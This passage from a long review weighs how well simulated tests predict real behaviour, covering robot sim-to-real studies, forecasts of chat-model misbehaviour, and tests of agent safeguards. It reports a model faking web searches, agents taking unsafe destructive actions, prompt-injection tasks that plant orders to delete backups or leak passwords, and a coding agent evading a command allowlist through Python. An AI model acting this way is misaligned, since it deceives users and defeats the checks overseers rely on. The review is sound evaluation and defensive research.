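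Wang and colleagues argue that this bias doesn't make the simulator less useful, since a policy that does much better than another in simulation is still likely to do better in reality. That holds for a developer choosing which policy to try on a robot, but the bias does make the simulator less useful for deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to use. The 20 starting positions also came from the range covered by the simulator's training data, so the study doesn't show how well the simulator predicts less familiar situations.

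Overstatement can be worse when developers train a policy in the same simulator that they use to test it. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is another system that reconstructs a scene from video. In its main comparison, with five kinds of policy and seven tasks, the mean correlation was 0.911 and MMRV was 0.018. In a separate experiment, Ranawaka and colleagues trained policies on simulated demonstrations of 13 tasks and then tested them in both settings:

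| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy for this robot | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| General model, trained in the simulator | 51% | 45% | 6 points |
| Existing policy, trained further in the simulator | 61% | 46% | 15 points |

Further training raised the existing policy's success by 31 points in the simulator but only 18 points on the real robot. The policy probably learned some habits that only work in the simulator, much as Habitat's agents learned to slide along walls. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because on seven tasks that weren't in the training data, the simulator overstated success by 11 points before the further training and only 7 after it.

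### Few policies and a wide range of ability

A correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real scores is weak evidence that a simulator predicts real performance if it comes from only three policies, because three points often lie close to a straight line by chance. If the scores were unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation would still exceed 0.9 about one time in seven, and 0.98 about one time in 16. A simulator that ranked three policies at random would get the order right one time in six.

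Sato and colleagues' simulator ranked the policies in the right order on both tasks, which random rankings would do only once in 36 times. The simulator therefore very likely carries some information about real performance, but these results don't show whether it could tell apart two policies of similar quality.

The range of abilities matters just as much. Suppose that a simulated success rate equals the real one plus an unrelated error, which is typically about 10 percentage points (its standard deviation). If s is the standard deviation of the real success rates, the expected correlation is roughly

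r = s / √(s² + 10²)

This gives 0.95 for a mixture of excellent and hopeless policies (s = 30 points) and 0.45 for a group of similar policies (s = 5 points), even though the simulator is equally accurate in both cases.

Researchers often deliberately widen the range of performance among the policies they test. Sato and colleagues trained one policy from scratch for this purpose, and both Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues included checkpoints from partway through training. This is a reasonable way to check whether large differences in performance show up in a simulator. But developers mostly need help choosing between two finished policies, and a half-trained policy is usually easy to recognise as worse than a finished one. Checkpoints of one policy also tend to share its strengths and weaknesses, so ten of them are weaker evidence than ten separate policies.

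MMRV has the opposite problem. If all the real success rates lie within 5 percentage points of each other, it can't exceed 0.05, even when the simulator reverses the whole ranking. A low MMRV can therefore mean that the simulator is good, or just that the policies had similar real success rates. Readers need the individual success rates, with their margins of error, to know which.

The difference in performance between two policies can also depend on how the test's instructions are worded. In the virtual scenes of Kim and colleagues, a newer π policy beat an older one by 14 points at picking up objects, but by less than 1 point when the instructions used verbs common in the policies' training data. How well a simulator matches reality could therefore also vary with the wording.

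### Three simulators with the same policies

Developers usually validate their own simulator, on tasks and policies that they chose. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators built by other groups. It covers five vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which follow written instructions using camera images, and nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real attempts. The researchers changed the scene in four ways and measured how well each simulator ranked the policies after each kind of change. Rank correlations with the real robot were lower than in most of the studies above:

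| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting, colour or blur | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Position of objects | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | not tested | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real-world tests when the wording changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the lighting or image quality changed. A single correlation can hide this variation. SIMPLER may also have scored low because of the choice of robot, since its developers had matched the simulator to two other robot models.

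The table isn't strong evidence that REALM is the best of the three, and the researchers warn against reading it as a definitive ranking. Two unrelated rankings of five policies have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The real-world ranking is also uncertain because it rests on five attempts per policy, task and kind of change, or about 45 attempts per policy for each row of the table. Each real-world success rate could easily be off by 7 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the order of policies of similar quality.

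The researchers also asked whether the policies failed for the same reasons in simulation as on the real robot. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by moved objects, reworded instructions and changes in appearance. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena moved objects hurt performance most. Even if a simulator ranks policies correctly, a developer who relies on the wrong failure pattern will spend time fixing the wrong weakness. The researchers also report that simulators with more realistic failures rank policies better, but they compared only three simulators, so the evidence for this is weak.

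They then trained the policies briefly in REALM before testing them there, so that unfamiliar graphics wouldn't hurt their performance. The average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875, and MMRV halved from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the failure pattern matched reality less well than with no extra training, perhaps because the policies had memorised the simulated tasks and relied less on the instructions. Some policies became worse at some tasks, which the researchers accept because they wanted better predictions, not higher scores. They chose the number of demonstrations by comparing several options against the same real results, so someone using a different robot should expect less improvement.

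This step can also change the outcome of a comparison between simulators. Ranawaka and colleagues report that SimFoundry's mean correlation was more than 0.59 higher than PolaRiS's. They tested both without any training in the simulator, although PolaRiS normally relies on a brief period of it. The comparison is fair for someone who wants to test a policy unchanged, but less fair for someone willing to give it that training first.

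### Correcting the simulated score

Paired runs can also correct the level of a simulated success rate. The method, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, combines many cheap simulated runs with a few expensive real ones:

corrected success rate = mean simulated score over all runs + mean of (real − simulated) over the paired runs

The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second estimates that bias. If the paired runs are a random sample of the same situations, the simulated scores cancel out on average and only the real success rate remains, however bad the simulator is.

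Suppose that a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated runs. Researchers then pick 50 other starting positions at random from the same range and try each one both in the simulator and on the robot:

| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| Simulated failure | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

In these pairs, the success rate is 60% in the real world and 72% in simulation, so the simulator overstates success by 12 percentage points. Subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 58%.

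The corrected estimate is more precise than the real runs alone only if the simulator is good at predicting individual runs. With N simulated runs and n pairs, the standard error is

√[variance of simulated scores / N + variance of (real − simulated) / n]

In the example, the standard error is 6.3 points, compared with 6.9 for the 50 real runs alone, so the simulator adds about as much information as 11 more real runs. If the two settings had disagreed in only 4 pairs instead of 10 (three where only the simulated run succeeded and one where only the real run did), the standard error would have been about 4.2 points. Without the simulator, that precision would take about 135 real runs. If simulated and real outcomes had been unrelated, the standard error would have been about 9.5 points, and using the real runs alone would have been better. A refinement of the method avoids this problem by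 giving the simulated scores less weight when they predict real outcomes poorly.

So a simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be of little use here, because it might give each policy the right success rate but show it succeeding from the wrong starting positions. In 2025 Badithela and colleagues applied the method to robot policies and reported needing at least a fifth fewer real trials, which is a useful reduction but far from enough to replace testing on the real robot.

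The correction also depends on which pairs researchers use to estimate it. If they choose starting positions that are easy to set up on a real table, they will measure the simulator's bias only for those positions. Because the bias can differ between policies, as it did in the SimFoundry experiment, a correction for one policy may be wrong for its next version.

Rare failures are the hardest case for both robots and language-model agents. If a robot breaks something once in 1,000 attempts, 50 paired runs will probably contain no breakages. The measured correction for breakages would then be close to zero whether or not the simulator models them properly. The 50 real runs would show only that the breakage rate is below about 6%, by the 3/n rule from road testing.

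## How well agent tests predict deployment

Language model developers can approximate the paired runs used in robotics by taking a real conversation, cutting it off after one of the user's messages, and having a new model write the next reply. OpenAI uses this method, called deployment simulation, to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release, and has published how the forecasts turned out. There is much less evidence on safeguards, and it consists mostly of miss rates from tests that cover different harms and count them differently.

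### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix.
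3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Fix the list of behaviours and the instructions for the language model that grades them. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

They applied this to ChatGPT's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 behaviours on the list, eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe replies about suicide. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

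The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before any of them looked at the results.

Using the same grader for test and deployment results makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies in both, the forecast can match the measured deployment rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. The sample also left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the main results cover only ordinary chat.

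### How accurate the forecasts were

Across the three forecast releases, the simulated and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour's real rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

Some of these behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easy to achieve, as it does when robot policies differ greatly in ability. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, but also 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's real rates.

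A better question is whether the simulation can predict changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing test, called Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. That test covers nine kinds of harmful content, which gives 27 changes over the three releases:

| Direction of change predicted correctly | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
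|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The five large changes that only the simulation got right were all in two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing. In the three extremism cases, Challenging Prompts had found no failures in either the old or the new model, so it predicted no direction of change. The simulation's advantage holds for these releases but might be smaller for a different set of behaviours.

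The simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. A developer can't know in advance which behaviours will change, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best. But a developer that assumes no change gets no warning of problems, and a warning is the main thing it wants from a test before release.

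The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Detecting calculator hacking was also the method's best success at finding new problems. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective search of simulated replies found it, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

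OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours so rare that they occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tried prefixes from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside auditor could use estimates this accurate to tell common problems from rare ones, but probably not to detect a modest change between two models.

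### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one. For instance, a search tool might return different results. It can also be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by running GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own conversations. The total error is then a product:

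real rate / forecast = (real rate / simulated rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes) × (simulated rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes / simulated rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes)

The first factor is the environment error, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same on both sides. The second is the prefix error, since only the conversations differ. These errors can partly cancel. If the environment makes a rate three times too low and the old prefixes make it twice too high, the forecast is 1.5 times too low.

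Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking error was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8 (21 divided by 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected.

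This is good news for developers, because they can look for environment error before a release. They can simulate the current model on its own conversations, where they already know the real rates, and distrust the forecast for any behaviour whose simulated rate doesn't match the real one. They can't check prefix error this way, because nobody has talked to the new model yet. Prefix error was small here, but people were using GPT-5.4 for much the same things as GPT-5.2. It could be larger for a model that gained the ability to make payments, because users would make requests that no old conversation contains.

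### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent session is much harder to replay than a chat. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and servers that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would also risk causing the accidents that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model make up the tools' replies. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent running on GPT-5.4, and used them to simulate its successor, GPT-5.5. The model that played the tools had up to four aids:

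- the original session, so that it could repeat the real result when the agent gave the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

Another model judged realism by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and choosing the one it thought was real. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of comparisons when the tool model had no aids and in 49.5% when the tool model had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

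This shows that the simulated sessions look realistic to that judge, but not that they predict harm. The judge and the tool model were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. The researchers also spent eight rounds adjusting the instructions for both. A different judge might detect differences that this one missed.

A more basic problem is that the result averages all sessions, while serious harm is rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a destructive action, and the simulation reproduces these sessions so badly that the judge always spots the fake. The overall figure would fall only from 50% to 49.95%. A simulation could pass this test almost perfectly and still be useless for forecasting destructive actions.

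A better check compares the simulated rates of misbehaviour with known rates. OpenAI reports that when the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is evidence against a large environment error for the behaviours they measured. They also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but they didn't publish a comparison with its behaviour after release, and that kind of comparison made the chat study convincing. The forecasts cover what an agent does, so even accurate ones wouldn't show how many harmful actions a safeguard would stop.

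### One classifier, several miss rates

For safeguards, the best-documented case is Anthropic's action classifier for Claude Code. The first independent test of it came in April 2026, when Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tried the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests. The classifier's miss rates there were far higher than the two that Anthropic had published:

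| Dangerous actions | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, actions the classifier checked | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |

It is tempting to read the first two rows as a laboratory result and a field result, with the safeguard missing three times as many dangers in real use. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, even with only 52 real actions. A standard 95% interval (Wilson's) for a proportion p in a sample of n is

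[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With about 9 misses out of 52, p = 0.173 and the formula gives (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074, or 9.4% to 29.7%. For 57 misses out of 1,000, it gives 4.4% to 7.3%, so the two intervals don't overlap. The count of 9 is approximate, and Anthropic's rates may be averages over repeated runs, since its 6.6% figure for the first stage alone doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52.

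But the two sets contain different kinds of harm, and that alone could explain the difference. To test this, someone would have to write artificial versions of the overeager actions and see whether the classifier missed about 17% of those too.

The classifier's miss rate on new overeager actions could also be higher than 17%, because Anthropic used the actions behind that figure to tune the classifier's first stage and to decide what information the classifier should see. The confidence interval doesn't account for this, or for the dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

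### Ambiguous requests and coverage

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. They varied how precise the request was, how many things it might cover and how much was at stake. An action counted as unsafe if it would change anything outside a fixed list set for each request. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unsafe. Of those unsafe actions, 115 went ahead (81.0%, 95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

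Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% is coverage. The classifier never checked 51 of the 142 unsafe actions, because Claude Code allows some kinds of action without a check. Anthropic's figure is for actions that the classifier judged, so the closer comparison is with the 70.3% in the table. In terms of the product used earlier for field effect, the classifier stopped 29.7% of the unsafe actions that reached it, and 64.1% of them reached it:

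0.297 × 0.641 = 0.190

The safeguard stopped 19% of the unsafe actions. Checking every action at the same success rate would have raised that only to about 30%, so incomplete coverage was a smaller problem on these tasks than the checks' low success rate.

The false alarms show how hard the tasks were. Among the actions it checked, the classifier blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%), compared with 0.4% of Anthropic's ordinary traffic. It barely distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones, and blocked the safe ones slightly more often. A likely reason is that the right decision often depended on facts such as who owned a job, while the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

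The result also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Clearing out stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without that task the miss rate would be 64% (37 of 58). A benchmark's overall rate is a weighted average like those in the section on selected participants, but here the people who wrote the tasks set the weights.

Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, also found results concentrated in a few tasks when they tested agents on office work without such a safeguard. When the records needed to confirm permission were missing, the agents took a restricted action in 10.3% of runs, compared with 3.5% when the records clearly refused permission. Four of the 27 tasks produced 61 of the 100 restricted actions taken when records were missing. Without those four tasks, the difference between the two rates shrank from 6.8 percentage points to 1.8.

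Ji and colleagues say their figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, and they attribute the difference to the workload. They chose requests on the boundary of what the user had allowed, and nobody has measured how common such requests are in real work. Their controlled test produced a far higher miss rate than Anthropic found on real actions, so controlled tests don't always make a safeguard look better than it does in real use.

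Anthropic has updated the classifier since that test, giving it more information about the systems it protects after Apollo Research attacked it with artificial examples. The miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic warns that this is not the rate on real traffic. Neither figure shows how the new version would handle ambiguous requests.

### Guardrails that predict consequences

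A safeguard is meant to make the agent's work safer, and a low miss rate doesn't guarantee that it does. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely with no safeguard and 42 with the classifier. Nearly all of the improvement was in restarting services.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied a different design, in which a language model predicts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. They compared agents with no predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on the prediction. They tested four agent models in simulated digital office work and simulated household tasks.

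Optional predictions did little. For two of the four models, the safety score in office work was lower than with no predictions at all. The compulsory check had larger effects, shown here as changes in points compared with no predictions:

| Agent model | Office work, safety score | Office work, completion score | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +8.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
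| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +2.7 | +0.1 | +12.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +10.1 | −8.4 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +5.8 | −4.7 | −1.5 |

The check made all four models safer in office work, but only one of them completed more household tasks safely. The model that improved most in office work also had the largest drop in household safety, and the rank correlation between the two sets of safety gains is −0.8. With only four models, a correlation that low would arise by chance about one time in six, and the two safety measures differ somewhat. Still, these results are a poor basis for predicting the check's effect in a third environment, such as a company's own systems.

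The predictions missed many risky actions, especially those several steps ahead. But better predictions might not have helped much, because the safety gains didn't depend on accurate predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations given to Qwen with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points while its completion score fell by 10.5. When they completely reversed the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 and the completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that completes few tasks has few chances to break rules, so safety scores should be reported with completion scores, just as miss rates should be reported with false-alarm rates.

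The check also made the models process about six times as much text in office work and three times as much in household tasks. People might switch off a safeguard that adds this much processing, and a benchmark can't measure how many would.

### Testing several safeguards in both settings

None of these studies shows how well a safeguard's test result predicts its performance in use. Williams and colleagues came closest by measuring the same behaviours before and after release with the same grader, but they studied models rather than safeguards. A proper validation would make the same comparison for several safeguards, because data from one would show only whether its test was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

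Suppose that a company measures the miss rates of four safeguards in a test and then in real use. Two possible sets of field results are:

| Safeguard | Test | Field, same order | Field, different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| C | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| D | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Average | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |

In both cases the average miss rate doubles in the field. If the safeguards keep the same order, the test is still very useful, because the company can choose the one with the best score and double its miss rate to estimate the real one. In the other case, the rank correlation is zero and the test doesn't help the company choose. The company needs to compare both miss rates and rankings between the test and the field, and a measure like MMRV from robotics would show how serious any ranking mistakes are.

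The comparison is fair only if the company defines a dangerous action the same way in testing and deployment, covers the same kinds of harm, and either includes or excludes unchecked actions in both. It should also report false alarms in both settings. The safeguards should differ in more than small details, because four versions of one classifier, like checkpoints of one robot policy, are likely to share the same weaknesses.

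Getting enough dangerous actions from real use would be the hardest part. To estimate a miss rate of about 17% to within 5 percentage points, a company would need roughly 220 dangerous actions for each safeguard, about four times as many as Anthropic had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 10% and 17%, it would need about 370 for each. If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, as in the earlier example, the company would have to review about 370,000 randomly chosen actions to find 370 dangerous ones. Testing several classifiers on the same recorded actions would reduce the work, but a person has to answer approval prompts when they appear.

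## Domain randomization and varied test conditions

Developers who can't reproduce field conditions exactly can vary the conditions widely and hope that the range includes those found in the field. Roboticists call this domain randomization. They train a robot in thousands of simulators, each wrong in a different way, so that it can't rely on the quirks of any one of them.

### The training algorithm

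Let ξ stand for a simulator's settings, such as the friction of the table, the mass of an object and the delay between a command and the movement. The developer chooses a probability distribution p(ξ), usually by giving each setting a range. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Draw ξ from p(ξ) and set up the simulator accordingly.
2. Run the policy on the task and add up its rewards to get the return R.
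3. Adjust the policy's parameters, θ, to make high returns more likely.

Over many repetitions, this maximises the average return over all the simulators:

J(θ) = average of R(θ, ξ) over ξ drawn from p(ξ)

The same idea works for vision, where training minimises the average error. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains that the network learns to ignore a property only if the right answer doesn't depend on it. For example, a block's colour can vary freely because the block is in the same place whatever its colour.

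The simulator's accuracy still matters in domain randomization. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), developers usually calibrate the simulator against the physical system first, so that the random variations are likely to include the real conditions.

### Results on real robots

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate simple shapes on a table from a single camera image. They trained it only on crude simulated images with random textures, lights, camera positions and distractors (objects the network had to ignore). Its average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation, so randomization had narrowed the reality gap but not closed it.

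They also left out one kind of variation at a time. The average errors on real images, in centimetres, were:

| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variations | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No random image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving distractor objects out of the training images made little difference when the real scenes had none, but raised the error to four times its usual size when they did. Training with fewer than 1,000 textures also made the results much worse. A robot using the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, though Tobin and colleagues chose two of their most accurate detectors for this test, and standard software planned the arm's movements.

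In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng and colleagues varied the physics instead of the images. They trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target, and it did about as well on the real table as in simulation. OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation* says they randomized 95 properties, including mass, friction, delay and sensor noise. Policies without memory failed at the task. A policy with memory can estimate how slippery the puck is from the first few pushes and adjust, so it doesn't need one movement that suits every puck.

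In 2018 OpenAI used domain randomization to train a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a series of target positions. The real hand usually reached many targets in a row before dropping the block when it was trained with randomization, but usually failed at the first target when it was trained without it.

The next year the same hand manipulated a Rubik's cube. Conventional software worked out the solution, and the trained policy only had to make the turns. It completed most attempts at moderate scrambles but only a minority at the hardest ones. OpenAI had trained it with automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

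1. Start with a single simulator, so that every range has zero width.
2. From time to time, set one property to the end of its range, draw the others at random, and measure how well the policy does.
3. If its average performance there is above an upper threshold, move that end of the range outwards. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

Policies trained with automatic randomization did better on the real hand than one trained with ranges people chose, though the best of them also trained for much longer. Automatic randomization saves developers from guessing how wide each range should be, but the final ranges depend on what the policy can handle in simulation, so they aren't estimates of how much friction or delay varies in the world.

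### Why randomization fails

Randomization varies only the properties that developers choose. Tobin and colleagues mention several effects that simulators of the time left out, including loose gears, wear and parts that bend. Randomizing friction doesn't add these missing effects. Broad training can still give some protection against surprises, and OpenAI's robot hand kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together. But nobody can tell in advance which missing effects a policy can handle.

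Randomizing over too wide a range can make a policy overcautious. Suppose a walking robot that takes long strides scores 10 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, where it falls. Short strides score 6 on either. If a share q of the training floors is wet, long strides score 10(1 − q) on average, so training favours short strides once q exceeds 0.4. If only 5% of real floors are wet, long strides would average 9.5 there, 3.5 points more than the short strides the robot learned. A policy that could detect a wet floor would avoid most of this loss.

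Average performance can also hide rare, severe failures. If 5% of training floors are wet, training favours long strides even if a fall destroys the robot, unless the developer includes a penalty for that damage in the reward. This matters for AI agents that can take irreversible actions.

### Fitting the simulator to measurements

The main alternative is system identification, in which developers measure the real machine and adjust the simulator to match its behavior. This avoids training for conditions that never occur, but Tobin and colleagues call it slow and error-prone. The fitted values may also become outdated as the machine wears.

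The two methods work well together, because measurements can show where a range should be centred and how wide it needs to be. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) proposed a way to combine them. As *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) explains, the method compares a policy's behaviour in simulation with its behaviour on the robot, shifts the distribution of simulator settings to bring the two closer, and repeats. Developers of agent safeguards could similarly use deployment records to decide which permission layouts and session lengths to simulate, though those without such records would have to guess.

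### Training a safeguard and testing it

A developer of agent safeguards can train an action classifier on many phrasings and tool formats, hoping it will learn to recognise danger in all of them. The developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and test it under many conditions to find where it fails.

If a classifier is trained and tested on the same variations, a good result may only mean that it has memorised them. The test should therefore include whole kinds of variation that were left out of training, such as one agent program and one tool format, as well as individual examples that were left out.

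Training on varied environments can also make a classifier overcautious, like the robot with short strides. If half of the training actions are dangerous but only one in 1,000 is dangerous in real work, the classifier may learn to block far too many safe actions. Developers can correct for this by using ordinary traffic to adjust its blocking threshold.

### Models inside different software

Two recent studies show how much a model's measured safety can change when only the software around it changes. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and refusals. Each model answered the questions directly and through three kinds of software. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, one added a second call to criticise the first answer, and one, map-reduce, split the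 question into parts and combined the answers.

Direct answers were safe 75.9% of the time. The first two kinds of software each lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). Those averages hide large differences between models, shown here as the change in points under map-reduce:

| Model | All benchmarks | Sycophancy benchmark |
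|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | no valid data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| All models | −7.3 | +0.4 |

On sycophancy, large changes in opposite directions almost cancel out.

Much of the overall drop may come from missing answer options. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the calls that handled the parts rarely included the options. When Gringras restored them in a follow-up on the bias and truthfulness questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. People who use this software would get the worse answers either way, but the result doesn't show that the models themselves had become less safe.

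The critic's average effect was small, but it reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose answers were in the passage. When the passage didn't contain the answer, the share of correct "unknown" answers rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. Safeguards have a similar trade-off between misses and false alarms.

### The same protections in six coding tools

The models in that study answered questions and took no risky actions. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to agent safeguards in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They ran one model, GLM-5.2, in six coding harnesses. A harness, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, is the software that carries out an agent's tool calls and enforces its permissions. The 23 tasks were legitimate, but the files and services contained planted instructions to do something harmful, such as deleting backups or uploading a password.

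The researchers switched protections on and off over 2,500 trials. They measured attack success (the share of checks for harmful effects that came out positive) and the share of checks on the legitimate work that the agent passed. The table gives the results for six of the protections, in harnesses that allowed both settings:

| Protection | Attack success without it | With it | Best harness | Worst harness | Change in legitimate work |
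|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 5.0% | −24.5 points |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 18.3% | 95.0% | −1.5 |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 5.0% | +5.2 |
| Limits on external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 6.7% | 70.0% | +0.5 |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 0% | 97.5% | +0.3 |
| Approval by a second model | 95.6% | 29.2% | 0% | 81.7% | −18.3 |

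Attack success against limits on file locations was 0% in two harnesses and at least 90% in the other four, including two where users can't switch the limits off, so the 46.9% average isn't close to the result for any of them. The average for forbidden commands is also too favorable, because it excludes gptme, where the list of forbidden commands is always on and attack success was 40%.

Approval by a second model varied almost as much, though every harness used the same reviewing model and criteria. The harnesses probably differ in which actions they submit for approval. Even without network isolation, attack success in those tasks ranged from 17.5% to 100%, so the harness also affected how often the agent followed the planted instructions.

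In one trial, Qwen Code refused to run a harmful checking program that wasn't on its list of allowed commands. The agent then got around the block by running the same program through Python, which was on the list. A test that counted only the first refusal would have recorded the block as a success.

The percentages for individual harnesses are less certain than they look, because each protection had only two to four tasks, repeated ten times, and a single unusual task could change a result substantially. The trials also used one model and simulated services. But differences as large as 0% versus 97.5% on the same tasks are unlikely to be due to chance, and they are a strong reason not to assume that a safeguard tested in one harness will work in another.

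### A varied test for a safeguard

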